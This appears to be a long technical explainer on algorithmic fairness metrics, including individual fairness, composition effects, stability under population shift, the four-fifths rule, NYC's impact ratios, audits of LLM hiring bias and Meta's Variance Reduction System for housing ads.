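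Adding demographic parity as a second requirement makes the rule useless to the lender. Let p be the chance of seeing the better loan in the high cluster and q the chance in the low cluster. The minority's rate is 0.1p + 0.9q and the majority's is 0.9p + 0.1q. These are equal only if p = q, which means everyone has the same chance whatever their credit score.

Dwork and colleagues propose to keep demographic parity and the similarity condition within each group, but to relax the condition between groups. They call this "fair affirmative action", and it has two steps:

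1. Assign each minority member a probability distribution over majority members. Together, these distributions must cover the majority evenly, similar minority members must get similar distributions, and the average distance must be as small as possible.
2. Find the best rule for the majority alone, with a loss that also counts the minority members assigned to each person. Each minority member then receives the average treatment of the majority members in their distribution.

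In the loan example, the remedy matches minority members with high scores to majority members with high scores. It matches minority members with low scores to the low cluster with probability 1/9 and to the high cluster with probability 8/9. If the lender shows the better loan to majority members only when their scores are high, 90% of each group sees it. But a minority member with a low score has an 89% chance of seeing the better loan, while a majority member with the same score has none. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation of the condition between groups is at most the average distance from the first step. Here both are 0.8, so the remedy closes the group gap with the largest average violation possible under the theorem.

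They also suggest changing the similarity measure. On one view of affirmative action, the measure does not reflect potential left undeveloped because of unequal access to resources. A more accurate measure would then place the strongest members of the minority close to the strongest members of the majority.

### Fair steps can make an unfair system

The similarity condition still holds after any later step that uses only the outcome. But many systems combine several decisions about the same people, and Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that combining fair decisions can produce an unfair result.

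Dwork and Ilvento's main example is competition for advertising space. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, and one has just had a baby. An employer bids with probability 0.5 to show each of them its job advertisement. A household goods company bids for the mother with probability 0.6 and for the other woman with probability 0.2, which is fair if they are 0.4 apart as customers for household goods. When both advertisers bid, the household goods company wins. The mother therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the other woman with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any method of choosing the winner, some pair of individually fair rules fails in this way, provided that neither task's similarity measure is trivial (all distances 0 or 1).

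A check on gender alone may not reveal the problem. If the employer notices that its job advertisement reaches too few women and bids more for women in general, most of the additional women it reaches are not mothers. Men and women may then see the advertisement equally often while mothers still rarely see it. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would show this.

A platform can avoid the problem by drawing one advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for every user, and then applying only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser is equally likely to be drawn, both women have a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement. However, the advertising space stays empty more often. The mother's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 80% to 55%, and the other woman's falls from 60% to 35%.

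Repeated decisions for the same purpose can also widen a gap. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college admits the stronger one with probability 0.2 and the weaker one with probability 0.1. If both apply to five colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points. The gap nearly disappears after fifty applications, but few students apply to that many. Dwork and Ilvento show that adding a fair college to a fair combination keeps it fair if the existing combination and the new college each give everyone at least an even chance of an offer.

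Demographic parity can fail when people apply repeatedly, even when individuals become more equal. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of the other group has a 50% chance and half is certain of acceptance, so both groups have a selection rate of 75%. After two applications, the rate of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. The groups' selection distributions for a single application are identical, so any distance between them is zero and would not have revealed this gap.

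Pooling decisions from different periods can have a much larger effect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that two sequences of decisions, each with a demographic parity gap of zero, can have a gap arbitrarily close to 1 when joined. For instance, a bank might reject every applicant one month (1 from group A and 99 from group B) and accept every applicant the next month (99 from group A and 1 from group B). Neither month has a gap, but over both months the bank accepts 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

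Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study systems in which later decisions depend on who else remains. A company might hire a team and later promote its best performer. Suppose the company divides candidates into possible teams, hires one team at random, and promotes either everyone on it or no one, depending on which team it is. All candidates have the same chance of being hired, and teammates are treated equally. Yet members of the favoured team are certain of promotion if hired, while equally able candidates on other teams have no chance. Even a well-meaning company may greatly reduce minority employees' chances of being the best performer by putting each of them on a team with a more experienced mentor.

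Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan therefore design the hiring stage to suit a whole family of later promotion policies. The designer needs to know how differently those policies may treat similar people on different teams. Hiring must then give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team. To compare the resulting promotion scores, Dwork et al. combine total variation with earthmover distance. Under total variation alone, a guaranteed score of 0.70 would be at the maximum distance from a score equally likely to be 0.69 or 0.71.

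These results do not mean that every component needs correction. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces unfairness in a system that finds documents for a language model by changing only the component that reorders them. But someone still needs to check the final result, and for more than one division of the population. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but for mid-salary vacancies the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of the best-placed group. The agency kept no record of the candidates its search software left out, so the audit could not determine whether that stage was fair.

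### Stability when the population changes

Taturyan and colleagues take a fixed predictor and ask how its predictions respond to a chosen set of changes in the population. The predictor is ε-stable if none of these changes moves the distribution of its predictions by more than ε. Different sets of changes give different fairness criteria.

For demographic parity, the change is in the group mix. Let π be group 1's share of the population, and keep the make-up of each group fixed. If the predictor selects a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, its overall selection rate is

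P(π) = (1 − π)r₀ + πr₁ = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

This is a straight line in π, and the size of its slope is the demographic parity gap, so the line is flat only if both groups have the same selection rate. In an example from Taturyan and colleagues, the predictor selects 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so P(π) = 0.8 − 0.4π. The overall rate is 80% if everyone belongs to group 0, 60% in an evenly mixed population and 40% if everyone belongs to group 1. The largest possible change is therefore 0.4, which equals the gap.

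The same reasoning extends to any number of outcomes. If the total variation distance between two groups' selection distributions is d, changing one group's share of users from π to π′ moves the overall distribution by exactly |π − π′|d. On the job site with four job types, where d is 0.15, a rise in women's share of users from 50% to 60% changes the job type in 1.5% of all showings.

The other criteria fit the definition as follows:

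| Criterion | What changes | What stays fixed | What must remain stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | One person's features, by a distance of at most ρ | The predictor | That person's prediction, to within Lρ |
| Demographic parity | The group mix of the population | The make-up of each group | The overall selection rate |
| Equal opportunity | The group mix among the qualified | The share of people who are qualified, and the features of people with a given group and qualification | The selection rate among the qualified |
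| Equalized odds | The group mixes among the qualified and the unqualified, separately | The same as for equal opportunity | The selection rates among the qualified and among the unqualified |

For individual fairness, L is the largest allowed ratio between a change in prediction and a change in features. Dwork and colleagues set it to 1. Replacing person x with person y is a change of size d(x, y), so a predictor that is stable under all such changes must give any two people predictions that differ by at most L · d(x, y). Conversely, any predictor that meets this bound is stable under all such changes.

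So far this mostly restates known criteria. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the largest change in the overall rate is the same as limiting the usual gap. Their addition is to control the height of the line as well as its slope.

### Learning a stable predictor

Taturyan and colleagues choose a target rate t and a range of possible group mixes. They then limit the average squared difference between the overall selection rate and the target:

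average of (P(π) − t)² = (r₁ − r₀)² × variance of π + (average of P(π) − t)².

The first term is the squared parity gap multiplied by the variance of the mix. The second is the squared difference between the average selection rate and the target. If the predictor selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the mix is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the target is 50%, the first term is 0.16/12 ≈ 0.013 and the second is 0.1² = 0.01. A predictor that selects 60% of both groups satisfies demographic parity, so its first term is zero, but its second term is still 0.01.

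The training method has three steps:

1. Draw 30 group mixes at random. For each, train a logistic regression on the same data, with weights that imitate that mix.
2. Estimate every model's overall selection rate at 60 group mixes.
3. Find the weighted average of the models with the lowest estimated loss that keeps the squared difference below a limit δ. Standard software can solve this problem, a second-order cone program.

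The pool also contains two constant predictors, which ensure that a solution exists. In most experiments, it also includes 20 models trained on partly flipped labels. To keep the third step simple, the method minimises the average of the models' losses, which is at least as high as the loss of the averaged model. This simplification can reduce accuracy.

Taturyan and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling errors that shrink with more data, the parity gap is at most √δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of π. The overall rate at any mix π′ in the chosen range differs from t by at most √δ(1 + |π′ − average of π|/σ). For example, if π varies evenly between 5% and 95% and δ is set to allow a parity gap of 0.01, the overall rate stays within about 0.7 percentage points of t throughout the range.

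In the largest experiment, they trained models to predict income from US census survey data on 80,000 people in California, with race as the group. They then tested the models in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were White. The next table gives the results for demographic parity with an allowed gap of 0.01. Accuracy and the parity gap are averages over the states. The deployment gap is the largest difference in any state between the overall rate and the target.

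| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Training with a parity constraint | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Shifty, an earlier method for changing populations | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |
| Taturyan and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |

Their method had the smallest deployment gap and the highest accuracy, but not the smallest parity gap. For equal opportunity, its deployment gap was 0.030, compared with 0.142 for training with a constraint. On Adult, a standard income dataset, it lost more accuracy than the other methods at low parity gaps.

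The deployment gap somewhat favours Taturyan and colleagues' method, because they set the target to the ordinary model's average prediction and the rival methods did not aim for it. This choice of target helps to explain why ordinary training has the second-smallest deployment gap in the table despite having by far the largest parity gap. An agency with a fixed number of places benefits from staying near a target, but doing so does not ensure that groups are treated equally.

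The parity gap of 0.052 is also well above the allowed 0.01. The guarantee assumes that only the mix of groups changes, but White residents of California may differ from White residents of another state in work, education and income. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between states do not exactly follow their model.

### Who chooses the similarity measure or the population changes

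The two proposals are connected because individual stability limits how much the overall approval rate can change with the mix of groups. The lender's rule above approves 56% of men and 46% of women, so its overall approval rate falls by 10 points as the applicants go from all men to all women. The earthmover distance between the groups is also 0.10, so no rule that satisfies the similarity condition can produce a larger drop. The limit is looser when the groups are farther apart.

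That closeness depends on the similarity measure, even when the applicants stay the same. If the lender's neighbouring levels are 0.5 apart instead of 0.2, the allowed gap between men and women rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If all three levels are 1 apart from each other, the allowed gap is 0.30, and approving only the high level becomes acceptable.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and Dwork and Ilvento later described the need for one as the main practical barrier to using the framework. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose the measure, which should be public and open to revision. Credit scores, and the combinations of grades and test scores that some colleges use, already serve as rough versions. Machine learning could help compare people within a group, but Dwork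 and colleagues expect comparisons between groups to need human judgement. This is a serious difficulty because the earthmover distance between two groups depends directly on those comparisons.

The method of Taturyan and colleagues requires only group labels and, for equal opportunity, a record of who was qualified. But someone still has to choose which population changes a fair predictor should withstand. Requiring stability when the mix of the whole population changes leads to demographic parity, and requiring it when the mix among the qualified changes leads to equal opportunity, so people who disagree about the criteria will also disagree about which changes to consider. Stability under a changing mix also does not restrict whom a firm selects within each group, a weakness of demographic parity that Hardt and colleagues pointed out. The similarity condition does restrict that choice,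 provided the similarity measure places equally able men and women close together.

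## Hiring rates and the four-fifths rule

US employment practice uses a simpler test than either of these proposals. An employer divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning. The test needs no similarity measure or set of population changes.

### The rule and its legal status

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant,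 and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small.

A low ratio does not decide a legal case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has applied it to disparate impact, where a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) describes the three steps of such a case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

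The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make race-based decisions. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others, and lost the resulting Supreme Court case. The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that it is one of the few existing checks on AI hiring tools, which can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

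The opinion describes the Guidelines as still in effect. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still be liable for disparate impact because the opinion lacks the force of law. But federal enforcement has largely ended. The EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission and the Education Department have also given up the disparate impact approach in their own fields.

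The Guidelines may be rescinded soon. An EEOC (2025) notice lists four parts of the federal regulations that contain them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed them from the part on federal hiring, effective 31 July 2026. NT Lakis expects this removal to have little practical impact on private employers. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a final rule to rescind the Guidelines, as Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports, and the agency has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An agenda only states what an agency intends, as the National Law Review points out, so the Guidelines remain in the EEOC's regulations until a final rescission takes effect.

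The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. These reports date from 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that disparate-impact analyses need demographic data, according to Seyfarth. But the reports count current employees, so they can't be used alone to calculate selection rates, which require the applicant records that employers keep under the Guidelines. The government renewed its approval of this separate record-keeping duty until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026), although the EEOC's agenda includes a proposal to rescind it too.

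### New York City's impact ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the figure could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case.

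Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, with 56 of the men and 44 of the women above the median. The impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.79. When two groups are the same size and no scores are tied, their scoring rates add up to 100%, so the ratio falls below 0.8 when the difference between them exceeds one-ninth, or 11.1 percentage points.

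This method works poorly if the employer's cut-off is far from the median. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who make up 5% of the men and 2% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.40.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

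### Small differences and low ratios

Total variation distance cannot replace an impact ratio. With two outcomes, hired and not hired, the distance is the difference between the selection rates, and the same difference can be minor or severe depending on how high the rates are:

| Selection rates | Total variation | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates (lower ÷ higher) | Ratio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
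| 2% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 98% and 95% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The employer in the first row hires women at half the rate of men, yet has the smallest total variation distance. The second employer's distance is ten times that of the first, but it passes the four-fifths rule.

If the higher rate is r and the total variation distance is d, the lower rate is at least r − d, so the impact ratio is at least 1 − d/r. Keeping d at or below 0.2r therefore guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8. That allows a difference of 12 percentage points when the higher rate is 60%, but only 0.4 points when it is 2%. A fixed limit on differences, such as the thresholds Meta accepted for housing ads, thus gives little protection when few people are selected.

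An impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts as selection. On the job site with four job types, the ratio of women's to men's rates is 0.63 for type 1 jobs, 0.79 for type 2 or better, and 0.83 for type 3 or better, so only the last passes. Checking a single outcome can also miss a disparity in another. The employer in the last row of the table above easily passes for hiring, but rejects one group 2.5 times as often as the other.

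### What a limit on ratio distance guarantees

If the ratio distance is at most ε, then for any set of outcomes, each group's probability is at most e^ε times the other's. Setting ε = ln 1.25, or about 0.223, makes the largest allowed ratio 1.25, so the lower probability is at least 1/1.25 = 80% of the higher one for every outcome. The employer with selection rates of 60% and 50% just meets this limit, because its rejection rates of 40% and 50% have a ratio of exactly 1.25.

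Like the limit from total variation, this one survives later steps that depend only on the outcome and on chance. If K(r | o) is again the probability that such a step turns outcome o into result r, then p(o) ≤ 1.25 q(o) for every outcome implies

Σ p(o)K(r | o) ≤ 1.25 Σ q(o)K(r | o).

The same holds with p and q exchanged, so the lower probability of any result is still at least 80% of the higher one.

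A tool can pass the four-fifths rule for one outcome and fail it for another. Suppose it labels 20% of men "strong" and 40% "possible", and labels 10% of women "strong" and 40% "possible". If the employer counts both labels as selection, the rates are 60% and 50%, and their ratio of 0.83 passes. But if a recruiter interviews only the strong candidates, the ratio drops to 0.50, which fails. The ratio distance between the men's and women's label distributions is ln 2, or about 0.69, so an auditor who measured it would have found the problem before the interviews.

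If we replace K(r | o) with any nonnegative quantity f(o), we find that the lower group average of f is at least 80% of the higher one. Unlike the corresponding bound from total variation, this bound doesn't require f to have a maximum value. In the earlier example of a rare $100,000 bonus that only one group could receive, total variation was tiny, but the ratio distance is infinite.

A limit on ratio distance also limits total variation. Let S be the set of outcomes that the first group receives more often, and let x and y be the two groups' probabilities of S, so that d = x − y. Because x ≤ 1.25y, the distance d is at most 0.25y. The limit also applies to the outcomes outside S, where 1 − y ≤ 1.25(1 − x), so d is at most 0.25(1 − x) too. Adding the two inequalities gives

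2d ≤ 0.25(y + 1 − x) = 0.25(1 − d),

and therefore d ≤ 0.25/2.25, or about 0.111. Selection rates of 55.6% and 44.4% reach this limit. For a general ε, the limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). It is tighter than the simpler limit of 1 − e^(−ε), which would give 0.20, because it uses the ratio in both directions.

This does not cover a later stage that assesses applicants afresh. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, so the ratios between groups' rates also multiply. If women pass a CV screen, a test and an interview at 85% of men's rate each time, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's overall selection rate is 0.85³, or 61%, of men's, which fails it.

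### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues define differential fairness as a limit of ε on the ratio distance between any two intersectional groups, such as Black women and white men. Setting ε = ln 1.25 applies the four-fifths rule to all outcomes, including rejection, and to all of these groups.

Checking race and gender separately can miss large gaps. Suppose four groups of equal size apply for a job, and the employer selects 60% of white men, 40% of Black men, 40% of white women and 60% of Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so each separate check gives a ratio of 1. But across the four groups, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest is 0.67.

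Limiting the ratios between selection rates for groups defined by both race and gender also limits the ratios for race and gender separately. For example, the selection rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for white women and Black women, and the rate for all men is a similar average. If no rate among the four groups is more than 1.25 times another, no average of them can be more than 1.25 times another average. The auditor therefore does not need a separate, stricter limit for race or gender.

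The definition does not consider qualifications, which matters to anyone who regards merit as a legitimate reason for unequal rates.

### Estimating ratios from few people

The main practical drawback of a ratio limit is the amount of data it needs. If an employer has 1,000 applicants from each group and selects 20 men and 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.50. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.06, so the data are consistent with both a severe disparity and no disparity. If the employer instead selects 600 men and 500 women, the ratio is 0.83, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.90. The difference in selection rates is easier to estimate when selection is rare, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point in the first case and 4 points in the second.

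Small groups also cause false alarms. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and each person has a 20% chance of selection regardless of gender. On average the employer selects ten from each group, but chance alone pushes the lower rate below 80% of the higher one more than half the time. The Guidelines' exception for small numbers is therefore important.

Intersecting groups make both problems worse. Two sexes and the seven racial and ethnic categories used in New York's audits produce 14 groups and 91 pairs. Someone who looks only at the lowest ratio is likely to pick out a small group with an unlucky result. The city's rules let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which reduces some of the noise but also removes the protection for those groups.

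Foulds and colleagues deal with zero counts by smoothing, which adds a small number to each count. If an employer selects 4 of 20 people from one group and none of 20 from another, the raw ratio distance is infinite. Adding one imaginary selection and one imaginary rejection to each group changes the rates to 5/22 and 1/22, a ratio of 0.20. Smoothing can make very small groups look better treated than they are. For example, the same adjustment gives a group with no selections among five applicants an estimated rate of 1/7, or 14%. An auditor should report the original counts alongside the smoothed ratio.

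### Language models that screen résumés

Researchers auditing a language model can avoid small samples by giving it as many invented applications as they like. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He presented each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time, so neither gender had better CVs overall.

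Across 70 occupations and 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%. The difference is 13.8 percentage points, and the impact ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio was similar for mid-salary vacancies in Galdón-Clavell's Barcelona audit, but there women were disadvantaged.

Rozado's design probably produces a larger gap than ordinary screening would. The model has to choose one of two candidates, so a slight preference can decide between similar CVs. In a real pool, differences in experience would often outweigh that preference. But the result shows that the models used the names, since nothing else distinguished men from women on average.

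One possible remedy is to add noise to the sensitive information before the model sees it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, using a robot that had to deliver a confidential document to one of two human resources officers whose offices were equally far away. The officers were Tom, 25 and Asian, and Mary, 55 and American. Three OpenAI models consistently sent the robot to Mary, which gave her all the work.

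Liu and colleagues then randomised each officer's age, gender and race using differential privacy, a method that limits how much a released value reveals about the true one. Under the strictest form, no released value may be more than e^ε times as likely for one true value as for another. This limits ratio distance, so it still holds after later processing. As they lowered ε, the models divided the work more evenly.

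Meeting the four-fifths rule this way requires a lot of noise. For an attribute with two values, ε = ln 1.25 means reporting the true value only 55.6% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If the system randomises three such attributes separately, their ε values add up, so to stay within the same total, each may be correct only about 51.9% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the rest of the input is independent of the sensitive attributes. This is rarely true of a CV, where a women's college or a sports team can reveal gender.

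### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If an audit finds a low ratio, the employer may also need to examine whether it could have used a better model, which is the last step of a disparate-impact case. Machine learning often provides many alternatives because training involves chance, such as in the order of the data. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different selection rates. A developer can train several models, discard those that do not meet the business's needs and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups' selection rates.

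*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) studies when a developer can reasonably stop training new models in search of a less discriminatory one. It measures disparate impact as the difference between two groups' selection rates. The developer first decides how much it costs to train another model and how much a smaller gap is worth. If a model costs $200 and the developer values a reduction of one percentage point at $10,000, the search should stop when the next model is expected to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points.

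The developer does not know this expected reduction and can only estimate each model's gap from a finite test sample. Hays and colleagues provide an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction. The limit holds with high probability even though the developer looks at the results while deciding when to stop. A firm could show this limit to a court as evidence that it searched seriously. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten.

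Such a certificate covers only one training procedure. A developer who stops after 60 models might still find a much less discriminatory one by collecting better data or changing the inputs. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a larger search.

Choosing the model with the smallest difference in selection rates can also lead to one that fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose one model selects 10% of men and 6% of women, and another selects 30% and 25%. The first has the smaller gap, 4 points rather than 5, but its impact ratio is 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the second. If all the models select the same number of people from the same pool and the same group always has the lower rate, a smaller difference always means a higher ratio. An employer with a fixed number of interviews can therefore use either measure, but a lender whose models approve different numbers of people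 should check both.

Plaintiffs have a harder task, because they usually lack the employer's data and computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether a better model exists without training one as large as the employer's. For a given model size and amount of training data, each level of prediction error has a smallest achievable demographic parity gap. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for an upper bound on the curve relating this smallest gap to the error. A plaintiff can fit the formula using as few as seven small models, then extrapolate to the size of the employer's model. If that model is far from the curve, less discriminatory models with similar performance should exist.

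The plaintiff would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data, where it worked even when some of their assumptions failed.

An extrapolated curve would probably not satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants plaintiffs to identify a specific alternative and prove that it is equally effective, including in cost. The opinion could also discourage employers from searching for alternatives on their own. It treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, and a developer who picks the model with the smallest racial gap may have exactly that purpose.

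## Housing ads on Facebook and the Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US Justice Department to keep a total variation distance below fixed thresholds for most of the housing ads it delivers. Meta has to meet these limits, whereas the four-fifths rule only flags an employer for closer scrutiny. The distance compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it, so limiting it works differently from limiting the gap between two groups' selection rates.

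### The lawsuit and the settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's software then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Early complaints were about the advertiser's choice of audience. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta stopped letting housing, employment and credit advertisers target by age, gender or ZIP code (Meta, *Toward fairness in personalized ads*, 2023). It also stopped offering these advertisers a tool that finds users similar to their existing customers. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, also found similar users but did not consider age, gender or ZIP code.

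These changes did not solve the problem. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit that found that demographic bias persisted in Special Ad Audiences. Other researchers had shown that Meta's delivery software could favour one race or gender even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics. The department alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to target users by such characteristics (Reuters, 2022) and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on them (Department of Justice summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once and paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the Act allowed.

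The settlement required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build what became the Variance Reduction System. Meta also chose to drop Special Ad Audiences for employment and credit ads, as Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. Meta later voluntarily extended the new system to those ads.

### What Meta calls variance

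The system counts impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user, so a user who sees an ad three times accounts for three impressions. For each ad and each group, Meta calculates two shares:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that users in the target audience received over the previous 30 days, from any advertiser.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

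The "variance" of the ad is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups.

"Variance" here means the total variation distance between the make-up of the eligible audience and that of the actual audience, not variance in the statistical sense. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) calls it shuffle distance. The settlement's outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, calls it Earth Mover's Distance, which is also correct because the two distances are equal if every move from one group to another counts as one step.

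Meta calculates the figure separately for sex and for race. Suppose the eligible audience is 57% White, 10% African American, 18% Hispanic and 15% other, and an ad's impressions are 64%, 7%, 15% and 14%. The differences are 7, 3, 3 and 1 percentage points, and the variance is half their sum, 7%. Because this is a total variation distance, the share of impressions going to any combination of these groups differs from its share of the eligible audience by at most 7 points.

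Users report their own sex, but Meta does not ask for their race. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code with a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is at least 50%.

Weighting users by past impressions gives frequent users more influence on the baseline. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but men see 60 ads a month and women see 40, the eligible ratio is 60% men. An ad that Meta shows to men 60% of the time then has zero variance. Meta uses recent impressions because it cannot predict who will log on while an ad is running.

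It is unclear whether the weights are impressions of all ads, as Meta and Imana and colleagues describe them, or of housing ads only, as described in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). If Meta had earlier shown housing ads mostly to men, a baseline of housing impressions would contain the same skew, and repeating it would count as perfect delivery. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the civil rights group Upturn, argues that fairness targets should not depend on earlier ad delivery at all.

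### What a 10% threshold allows

To compare the settlement's thresholds of 10% and 5% with the four-fifths rule, we need to convert audience shares into selection rates. We define a group's selection rate as the number of times its members see this ad for each of the group's impressions in the eligible baseline. This rate is proportional to the group's delivery ratio divided by its eligible ratio.

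Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%, so the ad meets the 10% threshold. But men's share of impressions is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 times their share of the eligible audience, and women's is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 times theirs. Men therefore see the ad at 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 times the rate of women, well below four-fifths.

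More generally, let e be one group's eligible ratio, r₁ its selection rate, r₂ the rate of everyone else and r the overall rate. The group's delivery ratio is e × r₁/r, and r = er₁ + (1 − e)r₂. Substituting these into the definition gives

variance = e(1 − e) |r₁ − r₂| / r.

The division by r is an advantage over a fixed limit on the difference between selection rates, which gives little protection when an outcome is rare. If an ad reaches half as many people in every group, its variance stays the same. The weakness of the metric is the factor e(1 − e), which is 0.25 for two equal groups but only 0.09 for a group that makes up a tenth of the audience. The smaller a group is, the worse its treatment can be at a given variance:

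| Group's share of the eligible audience | Lowest relative selection rate at 10% variance | Lowest relative selection rate at 5% variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

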